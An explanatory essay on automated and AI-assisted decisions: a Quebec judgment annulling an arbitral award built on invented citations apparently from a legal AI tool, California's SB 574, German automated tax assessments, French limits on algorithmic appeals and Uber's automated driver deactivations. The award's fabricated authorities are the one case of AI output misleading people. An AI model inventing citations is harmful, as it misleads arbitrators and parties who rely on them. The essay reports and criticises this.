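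Centre de Santé Osman, which houses and cares for adults, claimed about CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority for places it said it had kept available without payment from August 2019 to July 2022. The authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, and the deadline could be extended only if both sides agreed. ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, sent the notice on 1 August 2024.

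The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and they chose Michel Jeanniot. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late. Osman and ARIHQ then asked the court to set the award aside.

They argued first that the 90-day deadline was unlawful, since Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts that change the legal time limit for suing, which here was three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this because Quebec has a closed list of grounds for setting an award aside, and legal error isn't on it, so even a decision that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands.

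Their other argument was that Jeanniot hadn't followed the agreed procedure, because he had let AI do part of his job. A serious breach of the procedure is on the list. The evidence was in the award's own citations:

- Nobody could find an article that the award attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand.
- The reference numbers of three court rulings led to other cases, which had nothing to do with the point.
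- Quebec's legal information service confirmed that an arbitration award about a 30-day contractual deadline didn't exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in the Labour Code.

Jeanniot's own reasoning rested on no other authorities. The real ones appeared only where he summarised what the parties had argued.

The health authority objected that using AI is not a ground for setting an award aside, and that no expert had testified that Jeanniot used it. Sheehan agreed that using AI is not in itself a ground. But the claimants only had to show that delegation was more likely than not, and he thought the false citations made that conclusion inevitable.

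The court devotes much of its judgment to why delegation matters so much. Parties pick an arbitrator for his knowledge and judgment, so they are entitled to his own decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to justify a first impression often finds it was wrong. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects his opinion and nobody else's. He may use clerks, research assistants and translators, as long as he remains responsible for the reasoning.

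Sheehan said that AI errors don't always invalidate an award. A court must consider how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the result. If the arbitrator had used AI only slightly, or on a minor issue, the award might stand. The law firm Gowling WLG takes this to mean that a court may leave an award in place when the breach could not reasonably have changed the outcome. In this case the invented authorities were central, and a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked them up. Osman won a second hearing, which it may lose, and Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

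Oddly, Jeanniot's award would have survived if he had found real cases and badly misread them. He may have been right about the deadline, since Sheehan himself cited a real 2012 Court of Appeal decision that upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract. But the court also heard that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the outcome was uncertain. The court did not need to determine who should win, because its job was to protect the process the parties had agreed to.

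Jeanniot's account also makes the finding of delegation less secure than the judgment suggests. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* reports that he told a trade publication he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he didn't check. If so, he delegated the research but not the decision, although a reader can't tell this from the award. An arbitrator who adds unread citations to a conclusion he has already reached is careless, but that is a different mistake from letting software reach the conclusion.

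### Whether other courts would agree

The Quebec rule closely resembles provisions in the New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards, and in a model arbitration law that many countries have copied. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* therefore predicts that the judgment will have some influence abroad, though most courts also ask whether the breach was substantial or affected the result.

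In England, the losing side would have to show substantial injustice to successfully challenge an award containing false citations. Mayer Brown thinks a challenge could fail if the arbitrator would have reached the same decision without them. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts a made-up citation alone would be enough for a challenge to succeed in the United States. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator.

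In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a dispute with the video game company, the claimant petitioned a federal court in California, saying that an AAA arbitrator had exceeded his authority by combining claims without consent and by using ChatGPT to decide the case. In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on either complaint. The petition raised no question of federal law, and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 that a federal court otherwise requires.

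That threshold could keep the question out of federal court for some time, because arbitration providers are automating small, simple disputes first, and those are the least likely to involve $75,000. State courts can hear such challenges, but their answers may differ from state to state.

### California's ban on delegation

California's SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026, restricts how arbitrators use generative AI. According to the official summary of its final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties. California statutes signed in September usually take effect on the following 1 January, so these duties should apply from 2027 unless the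 Act sets another date.

An earlier, more detailed draft of SB 574 barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions" and made them responsible for every aspect of the award. *SB 574* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that much of the draft's list of rules seemed to restate the ban on delegation.

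The draft would also have made judges disclose any use of generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. Legislators dropped that duty and instead told the Judicial Council, which writes the rules for California's courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI. Arbitrators therefore face a firmer rule than judges, which seems right because arbitrators' decisions, unlike judges', can rarely be appealed.

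The AAA opposed the July version unless legislators amended it. It wrote in a letter that many of the bill's aims matched its own AI standards, but warned that such safeguards could inadvertently hold back technology that helps the parties.

It is unclear whether the Act prohibits the AI Arbitrator. The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing, because the software only proposes an award and a person decides. This argument is stronger under the final wording than under the earlier draft, where it would have been difficult because a proposed award obviously could influence the decision. But if writing the reasons is part of deciding, as Sheehan held in Quebec, an arbitrator who adopts the software's reasons unchanged has arguably delegated part of the decision, so the award is safer the more she edits them.

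The Act may also conflict with federal law. The Supreme Court has held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state policies that interfere with the "fundamental attributes of arbitration", including its speed and low cost. In February 2026, while the bill was pending, Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration would risk such a conflict unless the Supreme Court ruled that automation is prohibited.

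Two companies that had chosen the AI Arbitrator would have the strongest case against SB 574, because the state would be stopping them from using a procedure that they agreed to and that a human arbitrator conducts. California could reply that the Act protects parties' choice of arbitrator by making sure that the arbitrator decides the case herself. That reply is strong for people like Osman, who never agreed to any AI, but weaker against two companies that agreed to use it.

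### Whether an award by software alone is arbitration

The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define "arbitration", so it is unclear whether the Act covers awards issued by software when the parties have agreed not to use a human arbitrator. Horton argues that the Act covers only decisions by a person, based on what "arbitration" meant in 1925.

Horton first cites the standard law dictionary of the time, which described arbitration as a decision by one or more "unofficial persons" whom the parties chose. "Person" meant a human being as distinct from a thing, and the closest word for software would have been "machine". The rest of the Act fits this reading. If the parties fail to appoint an arbitrator, a court appoints one, who acts as if "he or they" had been named in the agreement. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on similar wording in the Patent Act, "himself or herself", when it decided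 that an AI system can't be an inventor. Horton adds that the arbitration statute allows courts to cancel an award for partiality or corruption, and he thinks machines are incapable of either.

He argues that software isn't the kind of thing the word "arbitration" referred to, however good it becomes. He doesn't claim that an old statute can never cover a new invention. Courts would apply a 1925 law about "news media" to television, for example.

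The argument about corruption is the weakest of these. Although software can't take a bribe, its supplier can favour one side, and Horton himself warns that such systems may do the same. A court could fairly easily apply the ban on partiality to a rigged program.

The word "person" may also leave a loophole, because it can include a company. Horton accepts that parties could appoint a law firm or an accounting firm as arbitrator. A software company might then accept an appointment and let its program decide. A court would have to determine whether a human at the company must do the judging. Companies so rarely serve as arbitrators that the court would have almost no existing practice to consult.

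The contrary argument starts from the parties' agreement. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and judges have given parties great freedom over procedure. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, once joked that parties could choose almost anything short of trial by battle or, more doubtfully, a panel of three monkeys. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, asks in Bloomberg Government why an agreement to use AI shouldn't be enforceable too.

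This works well for AI assistance, but less well for software that decides alone. Parties can agree on how an arbitration will run, but they can't make another process arbitration just by calling it that, or the statutory term would have no limits. Schmitz herself calls enforcement questionable if no human signs off on the award.

If Horton is right, state law would govern, but it currently offers little support for AI arbitration. About twenty states have adopted a uniform act that defines an arbitrator as "an individual", and other states' laws also use the term "arbitration". Horton admits that his reading might amount to a nationwide ban until some state chose to permit the practice.

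The parties might still have an ordinary contract, as they do in expert determination. Software that calculates the amount due under a price formula could probably fit that pattern, but a program that weighs conflicting accounts of why a roof leaked would be harder to fit.

### An AI award with a human appeal

A right of appeal to a human might make up for the lack of a human arbitrator. In a construction dispute, for example, two companies would file their documents, and software would issue an award with reasons. The award would become binding after 30 days unless one side asked a construction lawyer or an engineer to review it. No arbitration provider appears to offer this yet.

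Horton briefly considers a similar arrangement, in which an algorithm decides first and a person can veto the result. He calls the problem tough but solvable, and points to *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score at criminal sentencing as long as the score was not the determining factor. By analogy, an arbitrator could use AI if she didn't treat its output as conclusive, and the process would then have meaningful human input.

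Applied to an appeal, this test gives different answers depending on what happens:

| What happens after the software's award | Has a person decided the dispute? |
|---|---|
| A party appeals and the reviewer decides afresh | Yes, much as in any arbitration |
| A party appeals, but the reviewer may correct only obvious errors | Only in part, because the software's view settles everything arguable |
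| Nobody appeals | No |

Most cases would presumably end without an appeal, since the savings depend on it. A supporter of the design could argue that a loser who passes up the chance for a human decision has consented to the result, much as in a settlement. That argument is respectable when both parties are companies with lawyers, and a state legislature could reasonably adopt it. It is harder to make under the present federal Act, because an unused power to veto is not input from a person. Having an arbitrator sign the unappealed awards wouldn't help much, because she would add only a signature unless she read the cases, and then the parties would be paying for the service the AAA already provides.

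Leaving the law aside, the design suits disputes between businesses better than most official decisions. Either side can appeal, so an error in either direction harms someone who can challenge it. The losing side also has a strong motive to read the award closely. Jeanniot, an arbitrator, had good professional reason to check his citations but missed the false ones, which the losing parties exposed in court.

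An appeal would also have given those parties a more useful remedy. The Quebec court could only cancel the award and make the parties start again. A human reviewer with the power to decide the case afresh could have disregarded the invented cases, read the real ones and ruled on the 90-day deadline. Sheehan noted that on an appeal, which has a different standard of review, a decision without legal error might stand despite a procedural breach.

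For this to work, the parties would need to see the reasoning that the AAA currently shows only to its arbitrator. They would also need a reviewer whose expertise suits the dispute, such as a lawyer for a delay clause or an engineer for weak concrete.

The design looks much worse in consumer and employment cases, where companies have the most to gain from it. Companies that stopped their customers and workers from suing as a group have instead faced thousands of individual arbitrations, each with its own fee. Horton reports that one provider, JAMS, wanted $18 million to handle the claims of more than 12,500 Uber drivers who said they were employees. Software could remove most of that bill. Horton thinks such claims are among the easiest to automate, and cites Blue J, a program that predicts whether a worker is an employee for tax purposes and is wrong about 10% of the time, a rate that would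 produce about 1,250 wrong decisions in 12,500 claims.

Those drivers had lawyers, who could perhaps appeal in bulk, but most people have no lawyer. AT&T had as many as 165 million customers between 2010 and 2019 and faced fewer than 100 arbitrations a year, even though consumers typically pay little or nothing to bring one. People who rarely start a case are unlikely to appeal when software rejects it. The company would have lawyers to read every award against it and could appeal whenever the sum was worth the fee. Even if both sides had the same right of appeal, the reviewers would mostly correct mistakes that had cost the company money.

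## Automated tax assessments in Germany and the French rule on appeals

Since 2017, German software may assess an income tax return and issue the bill without an official reading the return. The bill becomes final unless the taxpayer objects within a month, in which case the tax office must re-examine the whole case free of charge. This process is much like the construction award, which no arbitration provider offers yet. France also lets software make some official decisions about individuals, but a 2018 law forbids the administration from letting software alone decide the appeal. Both countries rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows national law to authorise automated decisions.

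### How software assesses a tax return

Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, the general German statute on tax procedure, allows tax offices to assess a tax, and later correct or cancel the assessment, entirely by machine, as long as nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The software uses the taxpayer's statements and any other information the office has. Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces the wording of the section.

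Automated assessments can usually draw on plenty of data. Employers, health insurers and pension funds report their figures electronically, and these count as the taxpayer's own statements unless she enters different ones. In 2024, 81.1% of income tax returns arrived through Elster, the tax offices' online portal, according to *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament.

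A risk filter picks out returns for officials to check. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, *Abgabenordnung (AO)* (1976), permits such filters on several conditions. Officials must check whatever the filter flags and be able to select other returns themselves. The system must choose enough returns at random for a full examination, which can catch errors in the taxpayer's favour too.

The authorities are not allowed to publish details of the filter if that could endanger fair and lawful taxation. For example, if people knew that the filter ignored expenses under €500 (an invented threshold), some would falsely claim €499.

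The taxpayer can also have an official look at her return. The form must include a field for anything she thinks a person should consider, and an entry there takes the case out of full automation. For example, a nurse who has paid for an unusual training course can explain why she needs it for her job. The field lets a taxpayer get human review before the decision instead of after it, but only if she anticipates the problem.

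The government proposed the reform because it was concerned about the tax administration's capacity. The draft, *Entwurf Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren* (2015), warned that without new rules the administration might become unable to do its work as the constitution requires. Staffing has not improved since. In 2024 the tax offices had the equivalent of about 96,900 full-time staff, some 700 fewer than in 2022, and nearly 6,900 posts were vacant.

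Even so, an official still handles at least part of most income tax returns. According to the government, 12.9% of income tax cases were fully automated in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024. The taxpayers' association BdSt gave a higher figure for 2024, nearly 22%, in its *Bearbeitungscheck 2024*, probably because it counted differently.

### What happens if nobody objects

The month starts when the notice counts as delivered. Since 2025, the law has assumed delivery on the fourth day after posting, as ADS's *Forum Ausgabe 36*, a tax advisers' magazine, explains. A notice posted on Monday counts as delivered on Friday, even if it arrived on Wednesday. The same rule covers notices that the office puts in the taxpayer's online account.

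From 1 January 2027, more tax notices will arrive electronically instead of on paper. The freenet article *Diese Änderung zum Jahresbeginn 2027 betrifft alle Steuerzahler* (2026) warns that people who are unprepared will miss deadlines. Assessments become binding if taxpayers don't object in time, so they need to open their notices. This change may therefore matter more to them than any improvement in the software.

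Once the month is over, the Fiscal Code allows corrections only for listed reasons. The office can still fix some errors, such as a typing or arithmetic error that the taxpayer made in her return, or its own failure to use an employer's data correctly. It generally can't reopen the case just because it got the law wrong. Suppose the nurse's course cost €2,000 and the office, knowing all the facts, wrongly treats it as a hobby. At a tax rate of 30%, she loses €600 if she lets the month pass.

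Someone who misses the deadline through no fault of her own can ask the tax office to treat a late objection as filed on time. Dieckert (2025), a client newsletter, reports a case in which a taxpayer's representative objected by email and the tax office later said that nothing had arrived. The Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, held that the representative couldn't prove delivery but wasn't at fault for failing to request a read receipt, so the office had to accept the objection as timely.

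### How an objection works

Ordinary taxpayers can object by letter, through Elster or in a plain email. They don't need a lawyer, a form or the correct legal term. An objection is valid without reasons, although giving reasons usually helps. Professionals face stricter rules. According to BdSt's *Einspruch im Steuerrecht* (2026), a tax court in Lower Saxony held that a lawyer objecting to his own assessment must use Elster, and that his objection through another official electronic channel was void.

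Filing an objection is free, though a taxpayer who hires an adviser normally pays the adviser even if she wins. In Shavell's terms, the cost of appealing is close to zero, so it does little to deter taxpayers whose assessments are correct. Germany accepts the extra work in return for hearing from people with small claims.

The tax office that issued the assessment also decides the objection, so the review is internal. The section that handles assessments usually reviews it first, and if that section doesn't grant the objection, the case goes to a separate objections unit in the same office. The reviewer is a tax official trained in both the subject and the law.

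Section 367 requires the office to examine the whole matter afresh, including points the taxpayer didn't raise. The nurse has to show that the course was for her job, which she knows more about than anyone, but she doesn't have to find a fault in the software. The official can then work out the tax from the documents and the statute, without knowing how the filter scored the return.

A full examination can also go against her. For example, the software may have accepted a deduction for her home study, but the official thinks the room doesn't qualify. He may raise the bill, but first he must warn her, give his reasons and let her respond. She can then withdraw the objection, which makes objecting much less risky. If she does, the original assessment normally stands, unless the Code allows a correction on some other ground, such as newly discovered facts.

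An objection does not postpone payment, so the nurse must pay the disputed €600 in the meantime unless she obtains a suspension. The office should grant one if there are serious doubts about the assessment or if paying would cause undue hardship. If she gets a suspension and then loses, she owes interest.

A dispute about a golf course shows what serious doubts can look like. Dieckert reports that a tax office valued the land at 10% of the municipality's average land price, a fallback for land without its own valuation. The owner objected that the resulting property tax would far exceed her income from leasing the land. The tax court of Hesse suspended the bill because an individual valuation normally takes priority over the fallback, and one was already under way.

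If the official agrees with the taxpayer, he changes the assessment and the matter ends. Otherwise the office issues a written decision with reasons, and the taxpayer has a month to seek external review by suing in the tax court. The court examines the facts and law for itself and can't leave her worse off than the decision she is challenging, but she may have to pay costs.

Not every objection gets an individual review. Thousands of taxpayers may object on the same legal point while a test case is pending. If a top court then rules against them, the tax authorities can reject all the remaining objections with one published order. Under an order of February 2025, *Allgemeinverfügung* (2025), those affected could not object again but had a year to sue. The order appeared in the Federal Tax Gazette, which few taxpayers read, so the longer deadline only partly makes up for not sending each of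 them a letter.

### What the objection statistics measure

Taxpayers filed 5,915,601 objections in 2024, according to the finance ministry figures that ADS reports. The offices resolved about 4.1 million and changed the decision in the taxpayer's favour in 68% of them. Taxpayers withdrew 17.6%, and the offices rejected 13.1% at least in part. That makes about 2.8 million changed decisions, a figure that an income tax advice association was still citing in July 2026, in Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern's *Fehler in der Steuererklärung gemacht?*

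The German figures cover every kind of tax and assessment, including the majority of income tax assessments, which officials handled, so they don't isolate the software's decisions. Even if they did, a reversal rate can't measure an error rate, as explained earlier with the invented systems. The figures therefore don't show that German tax software gets two-thirds of its decisions wrong.

Many of the changes also don't correct a mistake by the office at all. The ministry explained why in Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022):

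- Some people file their return only after objecting. The office had estimated their income because it had nothing else, and it replaces the estimate once the return arrives.
- Others remember an expense late. If the nurse forgot to claim her course and adds it in the objection, the office changes an assessment that was correct on everything it knew.
- Some object because of a pending test case. The office may respond by marking that point as provisional, which can count as a change in the taxpayer's favour even though the tax bill stays the same.

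Objections can also concern other decisions, such as an order for an audit or a refusal to let someone pay later. The ministry said it had no data on which kinds of decision people objected to, or on how many decisions the offices issued in total. It therefore could not calculate an appeal rate or a separate reversal rate for automated assessments.

The true error rate of the automated assessments could be quite low, since the filter is supposed to leave the simple returns to the software. The random examinations that section 88 requires could be used to measure it. If officials recorded how often they changed a result that would otherwise have been automatic, and in which direction, the authorities could publish an error rate without revealing how the filter works.

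The 68% is still useful to taxpayers, because somebody who objects, for whatever reason, has a good chance of a better result within the tax office and usually doesn't need a court. Taxpayers brought 46,120 lawsuits in 2024. ADS puts this at 1.1% of all resolved objections, but that total includes objections that succeeded and left nothing to sue about. The lawsuits equal about one in twelve of the roughly 540,000 objections that the offices rejected at least in part. ADS suggests that the effort and the risk of costs keep the number of lawsuits down.

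German tax offices had more than 14.5 million objections to deal with in 2024, including those left over from earlier years, and about 10 million were still open at the end of the year. A property tax reform had led to a very large number of objections in 2023. Some cases are on hold until a test case ends, often at the taxpayer's request, so slow officials don't explain the whole backlog. But taxpayers who have paid a wrong bill are out of pocket while they wait.

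### The French ban on automated appeals

The French law of 2018 on personal data generally bans decisions that rest on automated processing alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes an exception for administrative decisions about individuals, but the administration may not rely on automated processing alone to decide an administrative appeal. Such an appeal goes to the authority that made the decision or to its superior, so it resembles the German objection.

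The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, wanted a much narrower exception. One of its amendments would have let software decide only where it strictly applied legal rules to facts that someone had already established and classified by other means. Under it, a program could have multiplied a known income by a tax rate, but it couldn't have decided whether the nurse's course was a hobby. The final law dropped this restriction but kept the amendment's ban on automated appeals.

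A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which checks French statutes against the constitution. They argued that officials would be giving up their duty to judge individual situations, and that with a self-learning program nobody might know which rules had produced a decision. The Council upheld the law in Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), reasoning that software would only apply rules and criteria that the administration had fixed in advance. It relied on these conditions:

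- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the administration must explain the algorithm's main features to anyone affected who asks. If it can't do so without revealing certain protected secrets, such as those of national security, the algorithm may not decide alone.
- The person must be able to bring an administrative appeal, which the administration may not decide by algorithm alone. She can also go to court, and the judge can demand information about the algorithm.
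- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions.
- The administration must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in her case.

The Council derived its bar on self-learning systems from the last condition. An algorithm may not be the sole basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. An agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model, froze it, tested it and approved it, so that the rules changed only when the agency changed them. It would also have to explain each result in detail, and for a large neural network that requirement is probably harder to meet than the bar on self-revision. An agency couldn't meet it if its supplier kept the method secret, as the Houston district's did.

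The Council returned to the subject in a 2020 case about university admissions. Before 2018, a national system called APB had automatically sorted applicants to oversubscribed courses, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020). Under the newer procedure, universities could use their own algorithms to help rank applicants, and the law exempted them from the usual duties to disclose how those algorithms worked. In *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the Council accepted the exemption on the condition that, after each admissions round, every university publish the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. The Council also stressed that a committee has to assess each applicant's merits, so the algorithm can't make the decision alone.

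In 2023 the Council reviewed a law on the Paris Olympics that allowed a trial of software to spot suspicious events on surveillance video (Conseil constitutionnel, 2023). That law required stricter human control than the 2018 law, because an alert from the software could not by itself justify any decision about an individual. Under the 2018 law, the first decision takes effect and a person becomes involved only if someone appeals.

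### A full second look and a human one

The German rule is mainly about how thorough the review must be, and the French rule is about who carries it out, so either rule could fail where the other succeeds.

A French official who receives an appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone, but the 2018 law doesn't specify how much more he must do. If he glances at the file and confirms the algorithm's result, a court would find it hard to establish that he hadn't thought about it. He might not even look at the file, and an administrative appeal in France generally counts as rejected if the authority doesn't answer within two months. The appellant can then go to court, but her appeal may have been rejected without a human or a machine reading it. In Germany silence doesn't count as a rejection, and a taxpayer whose objection has gone unanswered for too long can sue without waiting for a decision.

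Section 367 requires the German tax office to examine the case in full, but it doesn't expressly require a person to do it, and section 155(4) allows software to change assessments as well as issue them. This weakness is less visible today because an objection with an argument in it is an obvious reason to involve an official. As software gets better at reading letters and receipts, though, a short-staffed office might argue that a program can examine a case in full and that no official is needed when the answer is clear, an argument the French law rules out.

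It is less obvious whether an official should have to decide every objection. If the nurse's receipt proves her claim, she would probably prefer a correct refund from a program today to one from an official next year. The case for a human is much stronger when her objection is rejected, since a second program may repeat the first one's mistake and she would still not have had a hearing. The French ban doesn't distinguish between granting an appeal and rejecting it. A narrower rule could let software grant an objection in full but require an official to decide before the office rejects any part of it. The tax offices could then correct easy mistakes quickly and keep their officials for disputed cases.

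The countries differ more sharply on what the appellant can see. In France, the notice must disclose that an algorithm made the decision, and the agency must be able to explain how. Germany keeps its risk filters secret and relies on the reviewer to work out the tax independently. Germany's approach is reasonable for income tax, where the statute determines the right answer and the taxpayer has the receipts. It would be a poor fit for a decision such as a university place, where an applicant who can't see the criteria has little basis for an appeal.

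## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 because its software had blocked drivers' accounts without anyone reviewing the cases first. Uber says drivers could dispute a block. If so, the design was much like the German tax office's, except that no statute authorised Uber to do this. A blocked driver also immediately stops earning through the app, no matter how long her appeal takes.

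### What Article 22 bans and allows

Both the fine and the earlier court cases turn on Article 22 of the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out the three conditions under which it applies:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. Someone who approves every output without thinking about it doesn't change this.
- The decision has legal effects, such as ending a contract, or affects the person about as much, as the refusal of an online credit application does.

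A company may still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are the closest EU law comes to a general right to appeal automated decisions. But Article 22 sets no deadline for the review and no standard of review, and it doesn't require an independent reviewer or a pause in the decision's effects while the person waits.

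The EU's data protection authorities read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. On their reading, a company breaks the law as soon as it makes a forbidden decision. They also expect the human involved in a decision to have the power and competence to change it.

### When a score is the decision, and what explanation is owed

The EU Court of Justice has issued two rulings that affect how people can challenge automated decisions. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA supplied the score, and a lender decided whether to grant the loan. The Court held that the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

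Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan because the applicant's score is low. The clerk can't tell her whether the score is wrong because he can't see how the credit agency calculated it. After the SCHUFA ruling, she can challenge the score with the agency, which has the data and the formula. The ruling also makes it riskier for a company to put an employee at the end of an automated process and call him the decision-maker, because if a fraud team nearly always follows the software's score, the score may legally count as the decision.

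The second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, arose from a case in Austria, where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula alone would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. That would at least show her which entries to check for mistakes.

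Companies often answer such requests by claiming a trade secret. Under C-203/22, they must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The Houston teachers could have used such a rule against the company that scored them.

### The French complaint and the Amsterdam judgments

The case that led to the fine began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the issues included poor information, transfers of data outside the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch authority.

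While the authority investigated, other drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam with the support of a British union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union. Four of them had lost their accounts permanently for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber told each of them the decision was final. Three of the messages didn't specify what the driver had allegedly done.

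Uber said that people had made these decisions. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and employees on a risk team then investigated under internal protocols that required them to consider other facts too. Uber closed an account only if two employees agreed. The district court accepted this in 2021 and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

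On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked from Kraków, Poland, and that the court had no examples of the team speaking to drivers after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the checks to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

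The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. The court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough.

The court found that Uber hadn't proved that the employees in Kraków had done more than symbolic work, but it didn't find that they had never opened the files. It is fair to require such proof, because a company can easily record what a reviewer checked or how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. If two employees had cleared a third of those drivers, it would have been hard to call their work symbolic.

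An interview is a less certain sign of careful review, because an employee can listen to a driver and still do what the software suggests, or clear her by studying a map without speaking to her. But the court had good reason to care about interviews. Software may flag a long detour as an attempt to inflate the fare when the driver was avoiding a closed road, and she is the person most likely to know the reason.

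The drivers also wanted to know how Uber's software had evaluated them. The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors it considered and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court answered that Uber could protect its secrets by withholding part of the information, so it had no grounds for withholding all of it.

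In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) welcomes this because people can't contest a decision without knowing its grounds. But Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to decisions made solely by software, since people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes.

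Because of this limit, the interviewed driver lost his claim to an explanation along with his claim under Article 22. A company can therefore avoid both the ban and this duty to explain by adding a modest amount of human involvement. That involvement may well prevent some errors, but a driver who is wrongly deactivated anyway has less information for her appeal than if no human had taken part.

Even after the drivers won in court, Uber was slow to explain their dismissals. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the district court found Uber still hadn't properly explained two of the dismissals, though it had explained a third. Uber had to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU.

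### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch authority's case concerned different decisions from those in the Amsterdam court case. In the court case, Uber had said that employees reviewed every decision, and the judges had to decide whether that review was real. The authority found that no human had taken part in the blocks it examined, which dated from 2018 to 2022.

Some of these blocks were for suspected fraud and were temporary. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples: Uber's systems concluded that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare, or had accepted trips without meaning to complete them. Other blocks were for low customer ratings and could be temporary or, if the ratings stayed low, permanent.

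| Decision | Finding | Uber's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent deactivation for fraud | The Court of Appeal found three of four decisions solely automated | Two employees investigated and had to agree |
| Temporary block for suspected fraud | The authority found no human involvement | Such blocks were usually brief |
| Temporary block for low ratings | The authority found no human involvement | Drivers can dispute suspensions |
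| Permanent deactivation for low ratings | The authority found no human involvement | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped both violations and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final decision.

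In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that Uber now offers human reviews, safeguards and appeals. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

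The dispute about permanent deactivations is factual, and Uber may turn out to be right. If it can show that a person decided each case, it will refute the most serious part of the authority's findings. After the Amsterdam judgments, though, it will probably also need to show what those people did. In *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the Dutch technology site IO+ expects the appeal to test the boundary between software that flags a case for a person and software whose recommendation is in effect the decision.

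The figure of 126 deactivations is less helpful to Uber than it looks. It covers one year and leaves out fraud blocks, which may have been far more common. It also amounts to only about one deactivation every three days in the whole of Europe. An employee who spent two hours on each would have needed 252 hours, or about six weeks of work a year, so Uber can't use volume, the usual excuse, to justify leaving humans out.

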